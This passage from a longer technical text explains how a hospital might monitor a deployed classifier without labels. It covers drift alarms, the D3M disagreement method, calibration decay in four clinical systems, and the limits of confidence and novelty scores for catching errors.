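Slice discovery needs labels, which a hospital may not have for weeks. Until they arrive, the hospital can compare a recent batch of inputs or outputs with an earlier one and raise an alarm if they differ. Engineers call this change drift, and it may be harmless. Leest and colleagues describe an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits from younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, a competitor's sale might have changed how younger customers behave, or a software change might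 have corrupted the data. Depending on the cause, engineers might need to wait, retrain the model or repair the data pipeline.

Repeated checks also produce many false alarms. A hospital that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, calculate that 81 independent tests at 5% have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. In their simulation of 81 tests on overlapping data, the chance was 23%. They recommend alarm thresholds that change over time to control the rate of false alarms.

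Ackerman and colleagues monitor the model's confidence scores instead of its inputs, so that changes that don't affect the model raise fewer alarms. But their method raises no alarm if the model gets worse while staying just as confident.

### Monitoring by disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alarm that should fire only when a change makes the model worse. The method, D3M, compares the model with other classifiers that fit the training data about as well. On familiar inputs, these classifiers should mostly agree. If they disagree much more on a new batch, the training data don't determine the answers for that batch, and the main model may be wrong. If a clinic simply starts to see more 60 kg patients, the classifiers should still agree, so the alarm should not fire.

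D3M works in five steps:

1. Train a network whose last layer returns a range of plausible logits for each input instead of one fixed set. The main model's output is the class with the highest average probability over that range.
2. Take a batch of ordinary inputs that the network didn't train on. For each input, draw one set of logits at random, convert it to probabilities, and draw a class. Together, these classes act as the outputs of one alternative classifier. Repeat this 5,000 times.
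3. For each alternative, compute the share of the batch on which it disagrees with the main model. Record only the largest share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 ordinary batches. Set the threshold at the value that about 90% of the recorded shares stay below.
5. After deployment, compute the largest disagreement in the same way for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

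For a batch of m inputs, the recorded number is

φ = max over alternatives k of [(number of inputs on which k and the main model disagree) / m]

Suppose the hospital uses batches of ten patients. The largest disagreement is 0.3 or less in 895 of its 1,000 ordinary batches, and 0.4 or more in the other 105, mostly exactly 0.4. With the threshold at 0.4, about one ordinary batch in ten would raise a false alarm. A new batch arrives, shown here with three alternatives instead of 5,000. L, M and H are the low, medium and high dose bands.

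| Classifier | Outputs for the ten patients | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | L L L M M M M H H H | |
| Alternative 1 | L L **M** M M M M H H H | 0.1 |
| Alternative 2 | L L L M M M **H** H H **M** | 0.2 |
| Alternative 3 | L **M M** M M **H H** H H **M** | 0.5 |

The largest disagreement is 0.5, so the alarm fires even though the average is only 0.27. D3M uses the maximum because a single plausible classifier that contradicts the main model on half the patients is enough to cast doubt on the main model's outputs.

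Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes in data known to reduce accuracy. A heart-disease model trained on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary received data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. A classifier of small photographs received CIFAR-10.1, a new collection that closely imitates its original test set, CIFAR-10. A model that detects cancer in tissue images received images from another hospital in the Camelyon17 collection. The table shows the share of batches that raised an alarm, with a false-alarm rate below 10% on ordinary data.

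| Batch size | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, the best competing method detected 98% of the heart-disease batches, 83% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and 96% of the Camelyon17 batches. The best competitor on CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17 was Detectron, which also uses disagreement but needs the original training data and further training for each check. D3M needs neither after deployment, which matters when the training data are private medical records.

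These detection rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues left out runs whose false-alarm rate on ordinary data was too high, and repeated the experiment until they had ten acceptable runs. A hospital could do the same check with its own ordinary data. But the researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the change under test, and a hospital can't tune its monitor to a change that hasn't happened yet. Results on small batches also varied widely, with a standard deviation between runs of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients.

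They also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data up to 2017 stayed about as accurate on later patients, and D3M raised few false alarms when its target false alarm rate was 5%. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then tested it on data with growing shares of patients over 85. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best competing methods. They report the hospital results in charts, without exact rates.

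### What the guarantee assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove limits on false alarms and missed detections for an idealized D3M, which searches all classifiers with a low error rate on the original data instead of sampling some of them. The proof assumes two classes, independent cases, and a relation between inputs and labels that doesn't change. The false-alarm rate can then exceed its target only by an amount that shrinks rapidly as the training set grows. Detection is guaranteed only if the largest disagreement any of these low-error classifiers can reach is higher on the new data than on the old. Otherwise D3M detects a decline about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many cases arrive.

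The link between disagreement and wrong outputs is weaker. If the true rule is among the classifiers that D3M considers, a rise in the main model's errors does mean that at least one of them, the true rule, disagrees with it more often. To show the reverse, that more disagreement means more errors, the proof requires disagreement to rise by at least

2 × (κ + ε)

Here ε is the error rate allowed on the original data, and κ is a limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs can change. That limit applies to the set of inputs on which two classifiers disagree, so their rate of disagreement can rise by at most κ. If κ is 0.10, the proof requires a rise of at least 0.20, but the largest possible rise is 0.10. The proof therefore doesn't show that an alarm means more errors, and the support for trusting an alarm comes from the experiments.

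D3M also can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and labels if the inputs stay the same, such as when the manufacturer doubles the drug's strength.

### Four clinical systems after deployment

Some failures exist only at the level of a group. Poor calibration is one, because a single patient's outcome can't show whether a risk estimate of 5% was wrong.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. The study measured ranking ability by AUROC and calibration by its slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, the actual risk is about 11% for patients with an estimated risk of 5%, and about 73% for those with an estimate of 80%.

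Each cell gives the value before deployment, in the first six months, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Usual delay of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
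| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In the first two systems, AUROC fell by 0.01 in the first six months, while the slope fell by 0.13. Staff who monitored AUROC alone would have seen little wrong, even though the risk estimates had already become unreliable. Hospitals often act when an estimate crosses a fixed threshold, so a shift in the estimates can change which patients get attention even if their ranking stays the same. The system that used scans is a partial exception because its ranking ability declined noticeably from the start.

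Kopanitsa also looked for signs that don't depend on labels. Calibration got worse as more input values were missing and as data arrived later, and these changes in the inputs often came before the decline in calibration. In the first two systems, the missing values were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished documentation. Changes in patient demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with calibration. A hospital can count missing values as soon as the model runs, so this warning sign is easy to monitor. The study shows only associations, in four systems at one organization, and it doesn't report how many false alarms such a warning would raise.

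### A rare error in a healthy batch

Group methods poorly detect an error that occurs only once. Suppose a batch of 200 patients includes one 70 kg patient for whom the model recommends 700 mg, and the other 199 doses are right. The batch's error rate is 0.5%, which looks excellent. That patient can add at most 0.005 to the disagreement that D3M measures, which is far too little to stand out from the usual variation between batches.

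Slice discovery has the same problem, partly by design. Konforti and colleagues rank slices for engineers to examine, and multiply each slice's score by

1 − exp(−N / τ)

where N is roughly the number of cases in the slice and τ is a setting. With τ = 10, a slice of 50 cases keeps 99% of its score, but a single case keeps less than 10%. This keeps engineers from chasing random errors, but it also puts the 700 mg dose near the bottom of the list.

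Batches also take time to fill. A ward with ten new patients a day needs 20 days to collect 200, and by then staff may have acted on every recommendation. An alarm applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't identify which patients got the wrong dose. To stop the 700 mg dose before a nurse gives it, the hospital has to check that recommendation individually.

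## Whether an unusual input predicts a wrong answer

The hospital can check a single recommendation before anyone knows the right dose by measuring how unusual the patient is or how confident the model is. Engineers who define edge cases as rare inputs expect errors far from the training data, where the model had few examples to learn from. Others define edge cases by the model's performance and expect many errors on familiar inputs near the boundary between two classes, where similar patients have different right answers.

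### A distant patient and a borderline one

Suppose the dose-band classifier has only two bands, low and medium, and two features. Low-band patients cluster around the point (−1, 0) and medium-band patients around (1, 0). The two groups are equally large, and each has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For a patient whose first feature is a, the true probability of needing the medium band is

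p(medium) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a))

The second feature makes no difference. The table shows the best possible classifier on four patients.

| Patient | Distance to nearer centre | Confidence | Chance of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | 12% |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| (5, 0) | 4 | 0.99995 | 0.005% |
| (0, 5) | 5.1 | 0.50 | 50% |

A patient at (0, 0) is typical, since 61% of patients are further from the centre of their own group, yet the classifier is wrong about such patients half the time. Only about one patient in 3,000 is as far from their group's centre as a patient at (5, 0), where the classifier is almost always right. Patients whose first feature is between −1 and 1 are 48% of the total but account for 86% of the errors.

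These figures hold only if the pattern continues where there are no data. If patients around (5, 0) need a high dose, a band this classifier doesn't have, the output is wrong despite a confidence of 0.99995. The hospital can't tell from the training data whether the pattern continues there. How well distance predicts errors therefore depends on how often the hospital sees distant patients who don't fit the pattern.

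### Detecting novelty and detecting errors

A novelty detector should flag every input from a new source or class, including those the model gets right, whereas an error detector should flag every wrong output, even when the input is familiar. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, complain that many researchers promise to detect errors but test how well their methods detect novelty. In their example, a classifier separates apes from bears. A photograph of a kind of ape missing from the training data is new, but the answer "ape" is right.

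A detector can identify every unusual input and still miss many wrong answers. Suppose a test set has 90 photographs of known classes, 10 of which the classifier gets wrong, and 10 photographs of a new class, all of which it gets wrong because it can only answer with a known class. A perfect novelty detector flags the 10 new photographs and accepts the other 90. Its AUROC for novelty is 1, but it has accepted half of the 20 wrong outputs.

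*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) scored nine detectors on both tasks, using 13 networks trained on ImageNet. Its 31,807 photographs of new classes came from the larger collection that ImageNet belongs to, so that a detector would gain little from differences in photographic style. For error detection, the study counted every answer on a new class as wrong. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors. The last column uses sketches of the known classes in place of the ordinary photographs.

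| Score | New classes | Errors | Errors, with sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.768 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.510 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.472 |

The largest logit was slightly better than confidence at finding new classes but worse at finding errors, although both tests count it as a mistake to accept a new-class photograph. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked those photographs almost identically. The largest logit did better on new classes because it gave higher scores to familiar photographs that the network had misclassified. Those higher scores make familiar photographs easier to tell from new ones but make errors harder to find, which is the conflict that Xia and Bouganis pointed out.

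Distance-based and similar scores can also react to changes that don't affect the answer. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. But a detector called ViM, which combines features and logits, ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs and the zoomed version as more familiar than 62% of them.

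### Jaeger and colleagues' comparison

Jaeger and colleagues brought together scores from four research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. Some scores use the softmax probabilities, either directly, as the confidence score does, or averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor train the network to estimate its own reliability. Mahalanobis distance and the largest logit come from novelty detection.

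The study used six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. The tests covered familiar images, new subtypes of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, new classes in a similar setting, and new classes from a very different setting.

They used AURC because some of these methods change the classifier as well as the score. For example, ConfidNet had ranked errors better than confidence averaged with dropout on two collections of small photographs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had a lower (better) AURC than ConfidNet on both collections (0.067 against 0.073 on the harder one).

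The next table shows AURC (lower is better) for a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For the second row, the network learned to sort images into 20 broad groups, with one class from each group left out of training.

| Test photographs | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
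|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| New kinds of object in known groups | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| New classes, similar photographs | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.470 |

Confidence did best whenever the right answer was among the network's classes, even if the photographs had changed. The novelty scores did better only on new classes, and only slightly. Across all six collections, confidence with or without dropout was best or close to best on everything except new classes, and no other published method beat it across the whole range.

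Earlier studies may have underrated confidence as a predictor of errors because of rounding. When a network's confidences are very close to 1, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, so those predictions can't be ranked against each other. On one collection, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for finding the transformer's errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

The exact order of the methods is less certain, since it often changed when Traub and colleagues reran these experiments with their own measure. In one comparison, the method with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking had scored better on AURC, because the other method made a few very confident errors. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

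The main result holds with either measure. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores using both measures, and scores based on probabilities were again the best at finding errors on familiar images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports that methods designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs are generally worse at detecting failures.

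### Silent failures in medical images

Bungert and colleagues extended the comparison to chest X-rays, skin lesions, microscope images of cells, and CT scans of lung nodules. Confidence averaged with dropout did best overall, but no score worked well on types of skin lesion missing from the training data. The AURC for plain confidence rose from 0.005 on familiar skin images to 0.493 on these lesions, meaning that about half of the accepted outputs were wrong, averaged over all thresholds. The best of the nine scores only reduced this to 0.455.

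The results also varied between hospitals. DeVries and Taylor's method was the best on skin images from one clinic but fell behind on images from another, so a hospital can't assume that a detector will work because it worked elsewhere. An earlier study, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), also found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence.

Bungert and colleagues plotted the features of skin images from a new clinic to see where the silent failures were. Most were at the boundary between benign and malignant lesions, as the performance view predicts, and others were outliers, as the input view predicts. A third group was deep inside the wrong class, including malignant lesions that were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data. They inspected only one example visually and gave no counts, but it suggests that neither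 distance nor confidence alone would find all the errors.

### The argument that classifiers can't measure novelty

Even if the hospital only wanted to detect novel inputs, a classifier's scores might not be the right tool. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Feature distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and confidence measures how much one known class stands out from the others, so neither is the probability that the input comes from outside the training distribution.

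A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs shows the problem with distance. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The problem with confidence appeared in another network, trained on cars and trucks, which classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

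Large networks have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images, with the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet photographs. On average, the networks accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images. Confidence can also be low for familiar photographs that show several objects. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with photographs of new classes, the AUROC was about 0.6.

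They then tested how much a better detector could achieve with the same features by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. They called its remaining error irreducible, which is a slight overstatement because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one can't. They also found that Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when it used only the most useful combinations of features. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so engineers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

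A perfect description of the familiar data wouldn't solve this either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model trained on familiar data can estimate only the denominator. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve with an average of 0, unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve with an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. Both points are equally far from the familiar average, so a distance detector would give them the same score, although one is far more likely to be unfamiliar.

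### Larger models and combined scores

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, and some of these happen to separate new classes from old ones. In the same tests, the share of new-class photographs that passed the confidence threshold fell from 83% for the smallest network to 56% for the largest. But Li and colleagues think this progress is too slow to solve the problem. Even for the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, they considered an error of more than 5% irreducible, and the best existing detector did considerably worse.

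Li and colleagues added distance and confidence scores together, which improved novelty detection for some networks on pictures of textures but gave no clear advantage on their other two collections. They point out that a network computes its logits from its features, so if a picture of a dog produces the features of a cat, the logits can't distinguish the two. These tests didn't measure whether combining the scores finds more wrong answers.

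Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide range of images from outside the known classes improved novelty detection in most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy on altered photographs of known classes by more than 10 percentage points.

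### Replies in defence of novelty alarms

If an input belongs to a new class, the model's answer must be wrong because the right answer isn't among its options. A detector that flags such an input therefore catches an error, which a check of the model's confidence may miss, as with the patient at (5, 0).

How much this reply matters depends on how common new classes are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients need a dose band that the classifier doesn't have, and the classifier is wrong about 10% of the other 990. New classes then cause 10 of the 109 errors, or about 9%. The reply also covers only new classes, not new sources. A 70 kg mastiff is new to the dosing records, but one of the existing bands might be right for it.

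An alarm can also be useful without measuring novelty exactly, as long as the cases it picks out have a higher error rate than the rest and the burden on the hospital is acceptable. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) report figures that help judge this in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, although they conclude that novelty is not a good proxy for performance. They trained networks to recognize ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy noise added. They then flagged test images by nearest-neighbour distance, using a threshold set to flag about 1% of images like the training data. The table shows the results for four of the networks on 1,345 real radar images.

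| Network | Images flagged | Error rate, not flagged | Error rate, flagged | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 24% | 48% | 47% |
| B | 30% | 15% | 31% | 47% |
| C | 16% | 17% | 28% | 23% |
| D | 32% | 8% | 22% | 56% |

Flagged images had 1.6 to 2.7 times the error rate of the others, so distance helped predict errors. But for three of the four networks, most errors were on unflagged images.

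On simulated images without the noise, the same alarm was almost useless. It flagged 891 of 1,345 images for network A, which got only about 16 of them wrong. The images were unusual because they were cleaner than the training data, which didn't hurt the network's accuracy. Network B had a lower error rate on the flagged images than on the rest. Rainey and colleagues are therefore right that a hospital can't infer a drop in accuracy from a rise in unusual inputs, but this doesn't rule out using distance to choose cases for review.

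Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier offer some support for using different alarms for different changes. In an older type of network, distance-based scores became more competitive as the new classes became less like the familiar ones, but in vision transformers other kinds of score performed best.

Flawed tests also explain some poor results for novelty detectors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark's out-of-distribution set contained a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, though the paper otherwise presents its findings as support for Li and colleagues' argument.

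### Evidence for a particular hospital

The hospital can determine which signal works better for its own patients by finding out what kinds of error its model makes. Suppose that, for the same number of alarms, low confidence catches 60% of errors on known classes and 30% of errors on new ones, while distance catches 20% and 80%, respectively. If the model makes 99 errors on known classes and 10 on new ones, low confidence catches about 62 errors in total and distance about 28. Distance would catch more only if new classes caused over 44% of the errors.

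To get these numbers, the hospital needs the right doses for a random sample of patients from actual use, not only those an alarm has flagged. The sample should also include patients whose right dose is outside the model's options, because leaving them out would bias the results in favour of confidence. A benchmark can't replace this sample, because the benchmark's designers decide how many new-class inputs to include.

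The hospital also can't reliably choose a detector by examining the network alone. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to use the arrangement of a network's features to predict which detectors would work well. Their predictions worked well between two related types of network, but on ImageNet networks and vision transformers the predictions did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

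A sample of current patients can't include changes that haven't happened yet. To test how detectors handle such changes, engineers can leave a class or a clinic out of the training data, as Jaeger, Bungert and their colleagues did, and count how many of the resulting errors each detector catches. They should repeat the test with several classes or clinics, leaving out one at a time, because a detector that does best for one clinic may do badly for another.

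## Whether two scores find more wrong answers than one

The hospital could check both confidence and distance, using low confidence to catch errors near the boundary between two dose bands and large distance to catch patients who need a band the classifier doesn't have. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues tested this kind of rule on images.

### Two thresholds for each output

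Their rule gives every output two scores. One measures how familiar the input is, and the other, usually the confidence score, measures how likely the answer is to be right. The system accepts an output only if each score reaches its own threshold.

Here are six invented patients. The first five are familiar, and patient F needs a dose band that the classifier doesn't have.

| Patient | Confidence | Familiarity | Output |
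|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | Right |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | Right |
| C | 0.85 | 0.30 | Right |
| D | 0.75 | 0.80 | Right |
| E | 0.55 | 0.70 | Wrong |
| F | 0.95 | 0.10 | Wrong |

With thresholds of 0.70 for confidence and 0.50 for familiarity, the system accepts A, B and D. It rejects E for low confidence and F for low familiarity, but it also rejects C, whose dose was right. If the hospital lowers the familiarity threshold to 0.20, the system accepts C and still rejects both errors.

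To compare such rules, Li and colleagues use the F1 score:

precision = right outputs accepted / all outputs accepted

recall = right outputs accepted / all familiar inputs

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first pair of thresholds has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/5, so its F1 is 0.75. The second has a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89. DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves, here 0.89. Confidence alone reaches at most 0.80, with a threshold that lets F through. Familiarity alone also reaches 0.80, with a threshold that lets E through.

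Their other measure, DS-AURC, adapts the area under the risk-coverage curve. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the one with the lowest selective risk. For example, to cover four of the five familiar patients, confidence alone accepts A, B, C, D and F, for a risk of 20%. Familiarity alone accepts A, B, D and E, for a risk of 25%. The two together accept A, B, C and D, so DS-AURC uses a risk of zero at that coverage.

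F1 is a poor target for a hospital because accepting one more output raises F1 whenever that output's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.67, the thresholds that maximize F1 would accept an output with a 34% chance of being right. DS-AURC also covers stricter thresholds, which are closer to what a hospital would use.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 and used another trained on ImageNet. They mixed each dataset's test photographs with images of other classes, some similar to the training photographs and others very different, such as handwritten digits or textures. They paired softmax confidence with 18 other scores, including Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, GradNorm and versions of SIRC.

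The table compares confidence alone with the best pair of scores for each measure. F1 is multiplied by 100 and the area by 1,000. A lower area is better.

| Familiar images and added images | F1, confidence | F1, best pair | Area, confidence | Area, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar | 67.42 | 67.67 | 202.59 | 196.46 |
| CIFAR-100, very different | 57.03 | 59.16 | 368.07 | 313.08 |
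| ImageNet, similar | 70.55 | 70.70 | 241.44 | 226.20 |
| ImageNet, very different | 79.05 | 79.60 | 98.15 | 77.30 |

The second score helped more when the added images were very different. With such images on ImageNet, it reduced the area by 21%, although F1 barely changed. With similar images on CIFAR-100, F1 rose by only 0.25 points, much less than better rejection could have added. The network was right on 77.32% of familiar photographs, so a rule that accepted all its right answers and nothing else would have had an F1 of 87.2.

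These figures overstate what a hospital could expect, because they use whichever of the 18 partners did best in each test. The best partner varied. On CIFAR-100, nearest-neighbour distance gave the highest F1 with similar images, and a score called Gram, based on correlations between features, did so with very different ones. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest areas. Comparing the pairs with confidence rather than with the best single score also makes the second score look more useful. With very different images on CIFAR-100, a novelty score called ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values, had an area of 335.99 by itself, and the best pair improved on it by only 7%.

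A score can work well in combination with confidence even if it performs poorly alone. In the test with very different images, Gram alone had an area of 548.61, much worse than confidence, yet combining it with confidence worked better than any other pairing with confidence. Confidence could catch the errors on familiar photographs, so Gram was needed only to reject strange images that the network classified with high confidence.

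GradNorm did badly at this task even though it combines features and output. Its area was 322.48 on CIFAR-100 with similar images, compared with 202.59 for confidence, and 454.47 on ImageNet with very different images, compared with 98.15. On CIFAR-100 it was also worse than confidence at recognizing unfamiliar images, which it was designed to do. Its AUROC for similar images was 0.760, compared with 0.808 for confidence. So combining features and output in one score doesn't guarantee a good ranking of errors. SIRC, which changes the confidence ranking much less, did slightly better than confidence on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet.

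The benefit of a second score, like that of any novelty alarm, depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) warn in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that unfamiliar images make up an unrealistically large share, often more than half, of the datasets in OpenOOD, the benchmark that Li and colleagues also used.

### Why two scores can't do worse on the test data

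Li and colleagues prove that DS-F1 is never lower than the best F1 of either score alone, and that DS-AURC is never higher than the ordinary AURC. A rule with two thresholds becomes a single-score rule when one threshold is set so low that every output passes it, so the best pair of thresholds is at least as good as the best single threshold.

The proof would also hold if the second score were the last digit of the patient's record number. Some threshold on that digit might reject a few errors by luck, and DS-F1 would count this as an improvement. When Li and colleagues paired confidence with itself, which adds no information, the area for very different images on CIFAR-100 still fell from 368.07 to 367.56. A difference that small is therefore not evidence that a second score helps.

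One of the paper's comparisons conflicts with the proof. Since an output must pass both thresholds, swapping the roles of the two scores shouldn't change the best result. But F1 was 67.46 with confidence in its usual role and ViM measuring familiarity, and 47.25 with the roles swapped. Confidence alone reached 67.42. The search probably missed the useful thresholds for ViM in its new role, so this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ViM is a poor confidence score.

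The guarantee applies only to someone who picks thresholds after seeing the right answers. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues picked them beforehand, using a mix of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 photographs, then applied them to other CIFAR-100 photographs mixed with handwritten digits. The table gives the F1 on this second set and the best F1 that any thresholds could have achieved there.

| Rule | Thresholds fixed beforehand | Thresholds picked on the test images |
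|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

With thresholds fixed beforehand, using both scores was still the best option, but only by 1.1 points. The wrong thresholds made the result 5.9 points worse, more than five times that margin. Either score alone with the right threshold would have beaten the pair with the wrong ones. The confidence threshold was further off than the ReAct threshold. Li and colleagues had set it at 0.927, but the best value on the test images was 0.371, because ReAct could reject most of the digits without the confidence score. The experiment used one pair of scores and one change of images, so it can't establish how large the loss usually is.

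### Setting the thresholds before deployment

The hospital should fix the thresholds of a two-score rule first, then judge the rule on patients whose data were not used to choose them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds tuned on held-out data may fail when the data change, and suggest generating artificial data to represent possible changes.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, gives a procedure for fixing a threshold with a limit on the error rate:

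1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels of the calibration cases.
2. Apply each candidate to the calibration cases and count the accepted outputs and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate among accepted outputs.
4. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most outputs.

One of Gogulapati's rules accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration photographs, and the model's answers were wrong for 15 of them. The observed error rate was 1.8%, but the upper limit on the error rate was much higher, at 4.0%, because Gogulapati compared 315 rules and set the limits so that all of them would hold at once with 95% confidence.

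Two thresholds need more labelled cases than one for the same guarantee. With 21 candidates for each score, the hospital would have to compare 441 pairs instead of 21 single thresholds. Under Gogulapati's correction, it would need at least 178 accepted outputs with no errors to certify an error rate of at most 5%, up from 118 with one score. The 5% limit holds only if future patients resemble the calibration patients.

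Studies disagree about how well thresholds carry over to new data. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) chose thresholds using four kinds of image corruption, and they matched the thresholds it got by tuning on the test corruptions. The two sets of corruptions may have been more alike than CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits. *SIEVES* (2026) applied one fixed threshold to five sets of questions about images. Its scores carried over in many settings, but the paper concludes that this doesn't establish that the error rate is controlled on new data.

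*VX-One* (2026), which classifies network intrusions, found no reusable confidence threshold. In five of seven tests on one dataset, the median confidence on a type of attack left out of training was at least 0.999. If most errors have a confidence that close to 1, a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejects nearly everything else. *VX-One* recommends combining a separate gate with the option to abstain instead of relying on one number.

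### A weighted sum instead of two cut-offs

Even with perfect scores and the right thresholds, two separate cut-offs aren't the best way to combine error risk and novelty. Franc, Prusa and Paplham prove that the best rule accepts an output when a weighted sum is small enough:

r(x) + μ × g(x) ≤ λ

Here r(x) is the chance that the output is wrong if the input is familiar, and g(x) is the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). The weight μ reflects how bad it is to accept an unfamiliar input, and λ is the threshold.

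Suppose a hospital accepts patients with an r of at most 0.30 and a g of at most 2. A patient with r = 0.29 and g = 1.9 passes both checks, while one with r = 0.01 and g = 2.1 fails the second. With μ = 0.1, the sums r + μg are 0.48 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.40 on the sum would reverse both decisions, rejecting the first patient, who is close to both limits, and accepting the second, who is slightly over one.

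The difficulty is estimating g. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that without assumptions about the data, no method is guaranteed to learn a nearly optimal rule from familiar data alone. They instead estimate g from unlabelled inputs recorded in use, which include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. A hospital would have such inputs within days of deployment, long before it had labels.

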